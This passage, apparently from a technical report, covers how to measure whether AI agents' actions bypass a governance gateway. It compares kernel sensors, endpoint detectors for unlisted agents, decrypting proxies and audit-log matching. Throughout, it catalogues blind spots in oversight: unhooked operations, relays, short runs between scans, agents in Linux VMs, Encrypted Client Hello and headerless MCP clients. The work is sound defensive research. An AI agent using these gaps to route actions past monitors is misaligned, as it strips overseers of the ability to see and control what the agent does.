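The reconciler checks the control's decision records against what Tracee recorded. When the control logged a refusal, the reconciler counts the action as denied only if Tracee recorded no trace of its effect. A control therefore fails the check if it logs "denied" for a file that appears on disk anyway. The reconciler also reports a finding when an event belongs to a class the control is supposed to inspect but has no decision record. It marks actions without enough evidence as "indeterminate".

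A bypassed action has no decision record, so the reconciler has no identifier to match. It can still recognise the action by its target because the test fixes in advance which file, program or address each action will use. Actions are much harder to attribute in production, where several agents and other programs may use the same database. An investigator there would need the process tree, timing or labels to separate the agent's connections from the rest, and all of these can introduce errors. Guardscope's precision applies to a control in a test deployment, so a company can't assume the same precision for its daily traffic.

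### What the runs found

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with a harness called Pi and repeated the HTTP gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw. The outcome counts were the same for both harnesses. The main gateway control was a module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

The gateway and in-harness runs matched the derived table for the actions in the workload. The HTTP gateway logged decisions only for HTTP tool calls. In T2, the network configuration also blocked the two direct connections, and Tracee confirmed that neither took effect. T3 added coverage of the calls to local tool servers. The in-harness controls checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions.

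The kernel-level control was ActPlane, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues developed to enforce policies on coding agents. Its rules can refuse an operation, kill the process responsible or only notify the agent. ActPlane checked seven actions. It allowed six, and in the seventh it killed the process as the process started. It missed eight other actions, including all seven tool calls.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
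|---|---|---|---|
| T3: gateway with forced routing | 7 tool calls | 2 direct connections | 6 other actions |
| T5: harness checks plus gateway | 7 tool calls | None | 2 direct connections and 6 other actions |
| T7: ActPlane | 1 direct connection and 6 other actions | None | 7 tool calls and 1 direct connection |

Coverage by action is 7 of 15, or 47%, in all three cases, but T5 and T7 have no checked action in common. Judging by the separate results, a company that used both would check 14 of the 15 actions. The remaining one is a direct network message that T2's filter would prevent. Nobody has measured this combination, and the 15 actions are not a sample of what agents do at work, so neither 47% nor 14 of 15 estimates coverage in production.

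ActPlane's result is far below what a control in the kernel could achieve, because such a control checks only the events for which it has a hook. Zheng, Wu and colleagues limit their guarantee to "every event delivered to a configured hook". ActPlane has hooks for starting and ending processes, using files and opening connections. A tool call that travels through a pipe or an existing connection neither starts a process nor opens a connection, which may be why ActPlane missed all seven. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the missed network message to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks.

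Zheng, Wu and colleagues, who developed ActPlane, tested it in their own benchmark by replaying 190 sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three controls at the level of tool calls. The difference came mainly from indirect violations, such as a forbidden command inside a script that the agent had written earlier. This supports the idea that a kernel control can catch actions that a harness control misses. But the benchmark is weak evidence about tool-server calls, because it drew its rules from the 607 rules collected earlier, which are mostly about running programs and changing files. Network operations account for under 1% of the clauses in ActPlane's versions of those rules.

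The guardscope table marks subprocesses (P3) as checked by in-harness controls, but process starts bypassed those controls in every run. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the processes were started in a different way. In P3, the harness receives a tool call to run a program, and its permission check can examine that call. The workload covered only P2, P4, P6 and P7, so its process starts presumably belong to P2, in which code already running inside the harness makes the system call directly, without a further tool call for the control to inspect. Toyoda and colleagues do not state this outright. Their boundary for P2 is also debatable, since they give a coding assistant's built-in tools for reading and writing files as examples of P2, yet use a call to a file-reading tool to illustrate what a harness's permission checks can inspect.

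The other 11 routes, including every entry marked "depends", were analyzed but not tested. They include four of the five routes that supposedly bypass everything below the kernel. The runs are good evidence that direct operations by the harness bypass the other controls, but they did not cover background processes, scheduled jobs, local helpers or requests from tool servers.

### Checking the sensor

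A faulty sensor usually makes a control look more effective than it is. If the sensor misses a direct connection, the reconciler has no event to compare with the gateway's log and finds no bypass. Missed events can also make a failed refusal look successful, because guardscope confirms a refusal by the absence of kernel events. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the sensor was working throughout the measurement.

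Some faults occur before the sensor records anything. ActPlane's programs failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they had to keep the test machine on one version. Fournier, in *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, describes similar problems from five years of running an eBPF security product at the monitoring company Datadog. A kernel routine may have a different name on another Linux distribution, or the compiler may have merged it into another routine, leaving nothing to hook. Datadog's software has a list of programs that must load and attach before monitoring begins. If any of them fails, the software does not start and reports the reason.

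A sensor can also start correctly but lack hooks for some kinds of operation. Fournier mentions 32-bit programs on 64-bit machines, for which some tracepoints never fire, and io_uring, a newer kernel interface that can open files without the usual system call. New kernel versions also occasionally add system calls, so a complete list of hooks may become incomplete over time.

Installed hooks can still miss events under load. The kernel limits how many return-side probes of one common type can be active at once, and silently drops further activations. Datadog therefore avoids relying on return-side hooks for essential events. This conflicts with Agent-Warden's design, which uses them to establish that an operation succeeded. An investigator still needs return-side hooks to separate bypassed actions from prevented ones, but can record the attempt with a different hook and use the return value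 as additional evidence. If the return value is missing, the record still shows the attempt, with its outcome unknown.

Events can also get lost between the kernel and the program that stores them. Falco, an open-source monitoring tool, passes events through fixed-size buffers, and the kernel side drops events when the receiving program reads them too slowly. Falco counts these drops in total and for categories such as process starts, file opens and connections. Its documentation suggests accepting losses of 1% to 2% on a small subset of busy servers. That may be reasonable for detecting attacks, which often produce many events, but it is too much loss to support a claim that no request bypassed a gateway. On a server that handles about 93,500 events per second, like the one in a sample report in the documentation, a 1% loss would be about 935 events per second, which could easily include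 agent E's ten exports.

Tracee prints a warning when a buffer overflow makes it drop events, according to its developer, Aqua Security. It can also report its health to other software, but Aqua Security's *Monitoring* lists this check as off by default. Guardscope requires a health report from the sensor for every run. Without a kernel sensor, Guardscope still processes the control's records but labels the results as self-reported and unverified.

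In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) set conditions for trusting their recordings of agents' file operations. They collected events from five sources on each machine and accepted a run only if every required stream contained data and every counter of dropped or overflowing events was zero. The software also had to identify the file path for at least 95% of the file references in the system calls, without excluding any relevant write. They kept one of the five sources out of the combined record to check the order of events independently.

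Counters of dropped events can read zero even when a hook is missing, because they count only events that reached the sensor. Chen and colleagues therefore also performed known operations and looked for them in the record. They combined four operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) with four kinds of target file, and all 16 cases appeared. An investigator measuring a gateway's coverage would need similar tests for process starts and network connections, which these 16 did not include. Such tests show only whether the sensor records an action. The investigator can check whether the control intercepts it by sending test traffic to the gateway.

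Even a sensor that passes these tests may miss some of the same actions the control misses. In the ActPlane runs, both relied on eBPF hooks in the same kernel. If neither had a hook for some kind of operation, the action would be missing from both records and the reconciler would find nothing to match. If the action was a request to a database on another machine, the database's own log could still contain it.

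## Finding unlisted agents on the endpoint

Investigators have to know which processes belong to an agent before they can match kernel events with a gateway's log. Toyoda and colleagues knew because their test program started the harness itself. On an employee's laptop, the agent may be a home-made Python script, which does not appear in software inventories because it has no installer. The process list shows it only as `python.exe`, like every other Python program on the machine.

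Canale and Soulis built a detector for unlisted agents on Windows *endpoints*, the laptops and other machines people work on. They first had to decide which observations could distinguish an agent from ordinary automation.

### Behavioural twins

A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. A rule based on this pattern could find agents that aren't on any list of products, just as security products already catch unknown malware by its behaviour.

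Canale and Soulis explain why such a rule falls short. They divide everything a detector can observe about a running program *p* into two parts:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

Here *β* is behaviour, which includes the process tree and the number, timing and volume of connections. The other part, *ι*, is identity, meaning any text or address that names a product or service, such as a publisher, install path or host name. Two programs *a* and *b* are *behavioural twins* if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or falsely flags *b*.

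One test agent is a Python script that contacts Anthropic's model service every five seconds and sends a harmless command to an open shell. A second script is identical except that it contacts the public index of Python packages instead. Every behavioural measurement is the same for both, so adjusting a threshold cannot separate them.

Canale and Soulis constructed their exact twins, but ordinary programs that behave much like agents are common on developers' machines. For example, `npm install`, which adds JavaScript packages to a project, downloads files over encrypted connections and runs installation scripts in a shell.

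The argument applies only to programs that behave identically. Many agents may differ from ordinary automation in ways that a more detailed detector could measure. For example, a model's answer often arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to start its next command soon after the answer ends. Canale and Soulis did not test a detector that uses such timing, but they accept that it might work.

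A connection to a model service is not enough to identify an agent, because it could come from a chat program that has no tools and cannot act on the machine. The detector therefore looks for both a model connection and signs of action.

### How Agent Detector identifies an agent

The resulting program, Agent Detector, runs two minutes after each logon and then every hour. It reads information that Windows already keeps, such as the process list and the table of open connections, and sends nothing over the network. Canale and Soulis sort the evidence into six layers. The table shows what each layer contained for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for a home-made script on the same laptop.

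| Layer | What the detector reads | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, install path, signature | `claude.exe` in a known path | Only `python.exe` |
| Runtime | Command line, parent and child processes | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
| Network | Connections and the services behind them | Anthropic's model service | Anthropic's model service |
| Installation | Program records, editor extensions, packages | Extension, package and launcher | Nothing |
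| Configuration | Settings folders, tool-server definitions | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Traces of earlier use | Recent activity in its history folder | Nothing |

Claude Code would leave evidence even when it was not running, but the script can be found only while it runs. Detection then relies mainly on the script's connection, so the detector has to identify the service it connects to.

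Windows' connection table gives a numeric address but no name. Agent Detector matches addresses to its catalog of 184 entries for model services and related sites in two ways. One uses the Domain Name System (DNS) cache, where Windows briefly stores recent translations of host names into addresses. If a model provider's name recently translated to the address that the script is using, the script is probably connected to that provider. However, many providers use a content-delivery network, whose addresses also serve unrelated sites. Agent Detector gives such a match low confidence.

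The other method checks connections against address ranges that a provider reserves for its model service, such as those Anthropic publishes. A match gets medium confidence on its own and does not depend on the cache.

The detector then reports a "probable agent", with medium confidence, if a process connected to a model service has a shell or an interpreter as a child or grandchild process. This rule can raise a low-confidence DNS match to a usable finding. It misses agents whose tools run inside their own process, such as tools that edit files directly, because these agents start no shell.

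Agent Detector also has rules for agents that never contact a known provider. They report processes that listen on the usual ports of local model software, programs that load a model-running library, and settings that direct model requests to an unfamiliar host. Agent Detector combines the evidence into one finding per tool and user, and rates each finding from "active" down to "residue", which means the leftovers of a removed tool. It never reads prompts or file contents. It also never blocks an agent, but if it finds an unapproved one, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

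The catalog also contains signatures for 39 tools, and these go out of date quickly. An earlier version reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a laptop where that agent was not installed. A different GitHub product had started using the same settings folder.

### What the bench found

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves, and 9 benign workloads. The agents used invalid keys, so they connected to real services but received no answers from a model. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary development tasks and a script that had inherited a setting for model requests. Each test ran for 32 seconds, and Agent Detector scanned three times in the last 24. The researchers repeated the whole set five times and compared four detectors:

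| Detector | Agents found | Benign workloads flagged | Components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Any process with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 |

In most of the five runs, with a standard user's permissions, both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, and the broader rule also flagged two of the laptop's own programs, a code editor and the Windows desktop program. Both programs keep encrypted connections open and start shells.

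Agent Detector found each of two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. One used OpenAI's service, and in two runs the cached name expired before the first scan. The other worked intermittently and closed its connection five seconds after each call. With administrator rights, which are closer to how the detector would run in a company, it found 11 agents and missed the intermittent one every time. The difference came from when the scans ran, since the extra permissions didn't make that agent harder to find.

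The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Canale and Soulis changed two rules after seeing results from the same bench. An early version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks. The researchers first blamed missing permissions, but the detector missed the same agents when run with administrator rights. It was looking up cached names under the wrong kind of entry. They corrected both faults, so those five tests show that the corrections work but are not independent tests of the detector.

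The definition of success was also generous. For two of the 12 agents, the intermittent one and one that controlled a web browser, Agent Detector established only that a process was communicating with a model. It found the same for a component that had no tools. If success requires evidence of both a model connection and a shell, the score is 10 of 12.

Nor do nine workloads say much about false alarms across a company. Even if they were a random sample of benign software, finding no false alarms among nine would be compatible with a rate as high as 34%, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval. The bench is better evidence about kinds of failure. Three further tests, which the table leaves out, covered cases that the researchers expected to be difficult, and Agent Detector missed all of them:

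- An agent reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server, that was not in the catalog or in any setting the detector reads. The behavioural rules flagged this agent, but they would flag its twin as well.
- An agent ran for five seconds and had stopped before the scan. Windows' execution history recorded that `python.exe` had run, which does not identify an agent.
- An agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. Its processes and connections do not appear in Windows' own tables.

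### The odds of a periodic scan

Whether Agent Detector found the intermittent agent depended on a timing difference of about a second. Over 15 runs, including some with the previous version, it found the agent in every run where the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start of the test, and in no others. The agent closed its connection at around that time. Both the agent and the scans followed regular schedules, so repeating the test mostly reproduced the same timing.

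Canale and Soulis ran the agent for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals to estimate the chance that a single scan would detect it. The agent had an open connection during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15. The estimate is therefore 15 ÷ 40, or about 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.54.

If *p* is the chance that one scan finds the agent, and scans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* scans finds it is

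1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Five scans would find this agent about 90% of the time. That estimate is fairly uncertain even assuming the scans are independent, since the ends of the confidence interval give 73% and 98%.

The chance may be well below this with hourly scans, because the calculation assumes that the agent is active during all five scans. Suppose an employee uses the agent for one 20-minute session a day, starting at a random time. An hourly scan falls within the session one day in three, and then has a 38% chance of finding the agent. The chance of finding it is therefore about 13% per day and about 49% over five working days. For an agent that runs on a schedule, the chance could be higher or much lower. If the agent always runs from ten past the hour until twenty past, and the scan always runs on the hour, the scan will never find it. Starting each scan at a random minute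 would fix this, but scans could still miss short sessions.

The figure of 0.38 also depends on the provider. This agent used Anthropic's service, so the detector could recognise the connection from its address alone. If the provider's service were behind a content-delivery network, a scan would also have to catch one of the agent's short-lived shells. That happened in only 4 of the 40 scans, and at that rate five independent scans would find the agent about 41% of the time.

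Long connections cause a different problem, because an agent that keeps one connection open has no reason to look up the provider's name again. The name then disappears from the cache while the agent is still working. Canale and Soulis kept 12 such connections open for six minutes, three for each of four providers. All 12 lasted to the end, but Agent Detector could not attribute any of them after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, attribution lasted 55 seconds in one trial and ten seconds in another, and it failed from the start in the third.

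If an agent holds such a connection for an hour and no other program looks up the name, an hourly scan has at most about a one in twelve chance of falling within the five minutes when attribution is possible. Later scans of the same connection will fail because those five minutes have passed. A detector that kept its own record of name lookups would avoid this problem, but it would have to run continuously.

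### From presence to coverage

After finding an agent, the investigator still has to compare the destination of its requests with the gateway's address to determine whether they pass through the gateway. An unlisted script may use the gateway correctly even when an approved coding assistant does not.

For requests to the model, the relevant setting is the *base URL*, the web address to which a program sends them. Many agents let the user change it with one environment variable, such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL`. Canale and Soulis have their detector record the host in this setting and, separately, the service to which the process is connected. Comparing both with the gateway's address gives the following cases:

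| Base URL | Observed connection | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Gateway | The agent uses the gateway for at least some requests |
| Gateway | Model provider | This connection bypasses the gateway despite the setting |
| Not set | Model provider | This connection bypasses the gateway |
| Gateway | None during the scan | The agent has the right setting, but its actual route is unknown |
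| Unfamiliar host | Unfamiliar host | The host may be a relay, and someone needs to identify it |

A program's base-URL setting alone may not show where it connects, because the program may ignore the setting or replace it with an address in its own code. An early version of Agent Detector wrongly treated every process with a base-URL setting as connected to a model. It now requires an actual connection, because a script that only runs `git` can inherit the setting from the user's account.

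The organisation also needs to list its gateway as a model service in the detector's catalog. An agent that uses the gateway has no connection to a model provider that is visible from the endpoint. Without the catalog entry, the detector may miss the unlisted agents that use the approved route, and the coverage figure will then be too low.

Suppose scans find 50 agents. Thirty are connected to the gateway, 12 are connected directly to a provider and eight have no connection at the time. If an agent counts as covered only when all its model requests cross the gateway, the 12 are not covered, and coverage among these agents is at most 38 of 50, or 76%. It could be as low as zero, since each of the other 38 may connect directly at another time. The total also leaves out agents that no scan found, and estimating their number requires comparing several methods.

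This calculation also covers only requests to the model. An agent can send every prompt through a gateway and still call a customer database directly. To cover tool calls, the investigator needs the addresses of the agent's tool servers, which may be in several configuration files. The tested version of Agent Detector reads the files in the user's profile but not those for individual projects, so it can miss a tool server that a developer added for one project.

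### Microsoft Defender's inventory

Microsoft Defender, a security product that many companies already have on their machines, now includes a similar search. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the general release of local agent discovery for Windows and macOS on 29 October, with support for more than 50 agents and MCP servers. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reports that by the Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft put the number at more than 60 local agents. The feature started with more than 20 earlier in the year.

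Defender recognises supported agents by observing their activity, so it does not depend on an hourly snapshot. But it looks for named products, such as Claude Code, Cursor or ChatGPT Desktop. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation that describes how to detect an agent that isn't a product. A home-made script could therefore run all day on a monitored laptop without appearing in the inventory.

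For the agents it recognises, Defender provides much of the information needed for the comparison with the gateway. Its inventory links each agent to a device and a user account, and lists the tool servers in the agent's configuration. Depending on the configuration, an entry includes the server's address or the command that starts a local server. A query published on KQL Search, a site where administrators share database queries, groups these servers by address and counts the devices that use each one. An administrator can remove the gateway's address from that list and investigate the rest. The remaining entries are only possible bypasses, because a configured server may never have received a request.

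An inventory that groups several projects into one entry can hide a connection that bypasses the gateway. Defender defines an agent as a combination of user, device and agent type. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, Claude Code running in 15 project folders for the same user on the same device appears as one agent. If 14 of those projects used the gateway and one connected directly to a tool server, a report that marked the agent as covered would hide the direct connection.

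Discovery also covers only devices enrolled in Defender for Endpoint with a Plan 2 licence. Digital Matters could not establish whether it works with the version of Defender in Microsoft's package for smaller businesses. Defender's discovery is generally released, but Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists it as still in preview for Windows' Linux subsystem, where Agent Detector missed agents.

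Even an enrolled device can stop reporting. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) warns that a device may be missing from the inventory or its sensor may have stopped communicating, and announces a preview of a dashboard that shows such failures. Agent Detector uses a simpler method: it writes a summary after every scan, even if it finds nothing. If a laptop sends no summary for more than a day, the security team knows it has no current evidence about that laptop.

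### Continuous telemetry

*Endpoint telemetry* (records of processes, connections and files collected on the machine) can reduce the timing problems of periodic scans. Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool from Microsoft, can log each new process, network connection and DNS lookup, along with the process that made the lookup. Canale and Soulis suggest using these records to report any process that looks up a model provider's domain name and then starts a shell.

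This rule combines identity and behaviour, as Agent Detector does, but it does not require both to be present during a scan. The five-second agent would leave a lookup and a new process in the log, where an investigator could find them the next day. A long connection would also be easier to identify, because the log keeps the lookup after the cache discards it. Canale and Soulis did not evaluate the rule, so its false-alarm rate on real laptops is unknown. A developer's program that asks a model for text and later runs an unrelated command might trigger the rule.

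Continuous records also take more resources to collect and store. An Agent Detector scan took 154 milliseconds at the median, which adds up to less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. Continuous records require a system that receives and searches events from every machine. They also don't include installed software or configuration files, so a company would still need scans to find an agent that was installed but idle.

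The rule would still depend on a list of model providers. An agent that used a relay missing from that list would leave a complete record of its lookup, connection and shell, but nothing in that record would identify the relay as a model service. Agents on personal laptops, or on company machines without Sysmon, would leave the investigator no endpoint record. If one of them queried the customer database directly, the request could still appear in the company's network records or the database's log.

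## Looking for direct connections in network traffic and service records

When an agent calls a service on another machine, the network and the server can each record the request independently of the gateway and the agent's machine. An investigator can search the network's records for connections that bypass the gateway, and the server's records for requests that the gateway never forwarded.

### Four levels of access to network traffic

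Suppose an agent on an employee's laptop calls a remote tool server directly. The connection uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic. What the investigator can learn about the call depends on how much of the traffic the company's equipment can read:

| Level of access | Contents | Evidence of the direct call |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Addresses, ports, times, numbers of packets and bytes | The laptop exchanged data with an address other than the gateway's |
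| DNS queries | Host names that machines looked up | The laptop looked up the tool server's name |
| TLS handshake | Server name and the client's encryption options | The laptop opened a connection to that server |
| Decrypted requests | HTTP headers and bodies | The tool's name, its arguments and its result |

Routers and firewalls can write a flow record for every connection, and these records are well suited to measuring coverage by bytes. In the earlier example, agent E's exports would appear as about 900 megabytes between its server and the database, compared with 100 megabytes between all five agents and the gateway. Coverage by bytes would again be about 10%. The investigator would have to exclude the gateway's connections to the database, because they carry the same 100 megabytes a second time. Like the kernel's connection records, flow records do not contain the queries, so the investigator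 cannot use them to measure coverage by action.

A host name usually identifies a service better than an IP address does, since many sites share addresses. But a DNS lookup does not prove that a connection followed, and a laptop with the answer cached can connect without a new lookup. The TLS handshake links the name to a particular connection, because the client normally sends the server's name unencrypted in its first message, the ClientHello.

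The handshake that opens an encrypted connection also gives a clue about the client software. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) sent simulated MCP traffic past standard network sensors. When the traffic was encrypted, the sensors recorded addresses, ports, flow measurements and the handshake. A fingerprint computed from the handshake indicated that the client was a program rather than a browser. But such fingerprints characterise the library a program uses, in this case a common Python one, so an ordinary script built on it could have the same fingerprint. When a proxy decrypted the traffic, the sensors could also read the MCP method names and arguments, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

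An investigator who has only service names needs a list of the services that matter. Canale and Soulis cite Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, which matches traffic logs against a catalog of more than 31,000 applications and cannot discover an application outside it. Names also can't distinguish an approved assistant from an unlisted script when both use the same well-known model provider.

### What Encrypted Client Hello removes

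*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard published in March 2026, defines a newer part of TLS that hides the server's name as well. The client obtains a public key for the hosting provider, usually through DNS, then prepares two ClientHello messages. The inner message contains the real server name. The client encrypts this message and places it inside the outer one, which names only the provider. The provider decrypts the inner message and uses it to connect the client to the right server.

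Servers with the same provider and visible configuration form what the standard calls an anonymity set. An investigator can see from the handshake that the laptop connected to the provider, but not which server in the set it reached. A direct call to a tool server could therefore look like a visit to any other site at the same provider. If the provider also hosts the company's gateway, approved connections could look the same as direct ones.

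Rescorla and colleagues point out that the extension does not hide a server's identity by itself. Unencrypted DNS queries still contain the name, and an address that belongs to a single server still identifies it. An investigator loses both clues when the client uses encrypted DNS and the server shares its address with others. The investigator also cannot reliably count the connections that hide the server's name, because clients that have no key for a provider may send a dummy version of the extension that looks real.

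A company can disable the feature through a group policy on managed devices, but this works only if the client software obeys the policy, and a home-made script with its own TLS library might not. The company can also decrypt the traffic at a proxy, which makes the whole request readable, including the server name.

### Recognising an MCP request

A decrypting proxy accepts the laptop's TLS connection in place of the server, reads the request and opens a second connection to the server. The laptop allows this because the company has configured it to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy must also distinguish MCP requests from other web traffic.

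Cloudflare sells such a proxy. Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe how its engineers first tried to find MCP traffic by searching the proxy's logs for host names containing `mcp` and for common paths such as `/mcp` and `/sse`. The protocol does not prescribe a host name or path, so the search can miss a tool server at an ordinary path like `/api` or pick up an unrelated service with `mcp` in its name. Cloudflare still recommends the search for older clients and past logs.

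Its 2026 method looks for a header called `MCP-Protocol-Version`, in which the client gives the protocol version it is using. Ordinary web requests have no reason to include this header, so the proxy classifies any request that has it as MCP, whatever the server's address. The proxy therefore needs no list of tool servers and can find servers that nobody in the company knew about.

The number of requests the proxy can detect by this header depends on the client's version of the protocol. Versions before 18 June 2025 did not define the header. The 25 November 2025 version requires it on every request after an opening exchange, in which the client and server agree on a version and the features they support. The client's opening request may lack the header, so the proxy can miss the first request to an unknown server.

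The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed the opening exchange. According to the project's announcement, each request now contains its own protocol version, client name and list of client capabilities, and no longer depends on a session. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page requires the version header on every POST request, the type of HTTP request that carries MCP messages.

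The `Mcp-Method` header, which the same version introduced, also makes tool calls easier to count, since an investigator can count the POST requests where its value is `tools/call`. The count may exceed the number of actions. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server returns a question and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached, so one deletion can appear as two calls.

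A count based only on the new headers would miss older traffic, which will not disappear at once. Cloudflare's software kit for agents, for example, tries the new protocol first and falls back to the old opening exchange if the server does not support it.

### Separating portal traffic from direct traffic

Once the proxy has recognised a request as MCP, it needs to know whether the request came through the approved portal. When an administrator routes the portal's outgoing requests through the proxy, they carry a source label, `mcp_portal`. Gerstenhaber and Johnson's basic rule combines the two tests:

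`experimental.is_mcp == true and not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")`

The rule blocks any MCP request that did not come from the portal. For a first measurement, it is more useful to leave the rule off and read the same two fields in the proxy's log. Suppose one week's log has 10,000 MCP requests to tool servers, 9,200 with the portal label and 800 without it. Coverage among the recognised requests is then 92%. If the administrator turns on the rule and the agents behave the same way the next week, the rule will block the 800 requests that would otherwise have bypassed the portal.

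Two details of the set-up can distort this figure. If nobody has routed the portal's outgoing requests through the proxy, the 9,200 requests are missing from the proxy's log and coverage appears to be zero. The connection from an employee's laptop to the portal is also MCP traffic that does not come from the portal, and Gerstenhaber and Johnson do not explain how the rule treats it. An investigator should exclude requests addressed to the portal, or each approved call may be counted twice, once as direct traffic and once as portal traffic.

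According to Cloudflare, besides missing calls to local tool servers, the proxy cannot inspect requests from devices off the managed network. It also cannot read the headers of traffic that companies exempt from decryption, often called "Do Not Inspect" traffic. Custom or nonconforming clients may never send the version header. Gerstenhaber and Johnson therefore treat the header's presence as strong evidence of MCP but draw no conclusion from its absence.

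The method also leaves out actions that do not use MCP. If an agent calls the customer service's ordinary programming interface from a shell command, the proxy correctly classifies the request as non-MCP. The request still bypasses the portal, but the 92% does not include it.

### Inferring agents from encrypted traffic

A company that does not decrypt its traffic can still analyse the size and timing of packets. Streamed answers and pauses for tool calls give an agent's traffic a recognisable pattern. Researchers have studied this kind of analysis mainly as a threat to privacy, but an investigator could apply the same methods to the company's network.

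Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. They divided each recording into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network on these counts. It identified the agent with an F1-score of 0.866, which combines precision (the share of identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of an agent's recordings that the classifier finds). It identified five kinds of behaviour with a score of 0.924. When the test included agents absent from training, the median score for identifying an agent stayed above 0.80.

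The researchers wrote prompts that would make each agent use its characteristic tools. They explain that if an email-writing agent is asked a casual health question, it may answer with the language model alone, which leaves little to recognise. Everyday use probably contains more such exchanges than the experiment did.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger dataset of 60,000 exchanges between users and ten language models, and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked on a task together. The paper's classifier used only encrypted traffic, and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of task with up to 90.7%. Random guessing among the ten models or ten kinds of task would be right 10% of the time. With traffic from only one agent in the group, the classifier identified the task with 66.5%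 accuracy when all the agents communicated with one another, and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

The classifier's accuracy depends on how closely its training data resembles the traffic under test. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on one of these two arrangements and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. In a separate test, accuracy in identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when they added instructions around the user's prompt. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, had the classifier choose from a fixed list of answers, and assumed that an observer could tell where each exchange began and ended.

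There is no such list for office traffic, and most of that traffic is unrelated to agents. Suppose a company's network carries a million connections a day, of which 1,000 belong to agents. A classifier that recognised 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag 900 agent connections and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Even a correct report of a direct connection doesn't identify the program that made it. The flow record gives a laptop's address and a port number, but an approved coding assistant and an unlisted script on that laptop can both contact the same provider. To find the process, the investigator has to match the addresses, ports and time with endpoint telemetry from the laptop. If the traffic was captured beyond a router that replaces internal addresses with a shared one, the record may not even identify the laptop.

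These experiments cover traffic between users and agents, or between agents and models, so they also don't test whether an agent's tool calls crossed a gateway. In measuring coverage, they would mainly help find cases to investigate, such as an agent whose model provider is hidden behind an unfamiliar relay.

The same analysis can reveal personal details about employees. Zhang, Deng and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the set of agents that person used. For 49 real users, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. They warn that similar patterns could expose health conditions or political views. Canale and Soulis object that a method that can infer conversation topics comes too close to content that a governance tool should not examine.

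### Matching a service's audit log to the gateway's log

The service that carries out an action can record it whatever route the request took. Many services keep an audit log, a list of actions with the account, time and object of each. An investigator can compare it with the gateway's log in four steps:

1. Choose a service and a period, and list every account or credential that agents use there.
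2. Take every action under those identities from the service's audit log.
3. Remove each action that matches a request the gateway forwarded.
4. Investigate the rest.

The comparison is simplest if the gateway gives each request an identifier and the service copies it into the audit log. Otherwise, the investigator has to match records by account, action, object and time. Mishra and Sharad list the steps for doing this across several services, which include translating each service's action names into a common vocabulary, linking the different names for the same user, choosing a time window and removing repeated attempts. Short windows can separate records of the same request, while long ones can combine different requests.

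Measuring coverage can be simpler than assigning actions to tasks, because comparing counts may be enough. If the database logged seven reads of record 4471 under the support agent's account between 10:00 and 10:05, and the gateway forwarded five, two reads reached the database by another route, and the investigator does not need to know which two.

Counts of forwarded requests and logged actions are comparable only if each request produces one logged action. A tool that fetches a customer's record and five latest orders may produce six entries in the database's log, so the investigator must find out what each tool does before treating extra entries as bypasses. The audit log must also cover the actions being counted. Some services record changes by default but record reads only when an extra setting is on.

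The caller's address can reveal a direct connection without the need to match the request to the portal's log. Cloudflare administrators can route a portal's outgoing requests through predictable addresses. If the service logs the caller's address, any request under an agent's account from a different address bypassed the portal. A request from an expected address must still be matched to the portal's log, because other programs may share that address.

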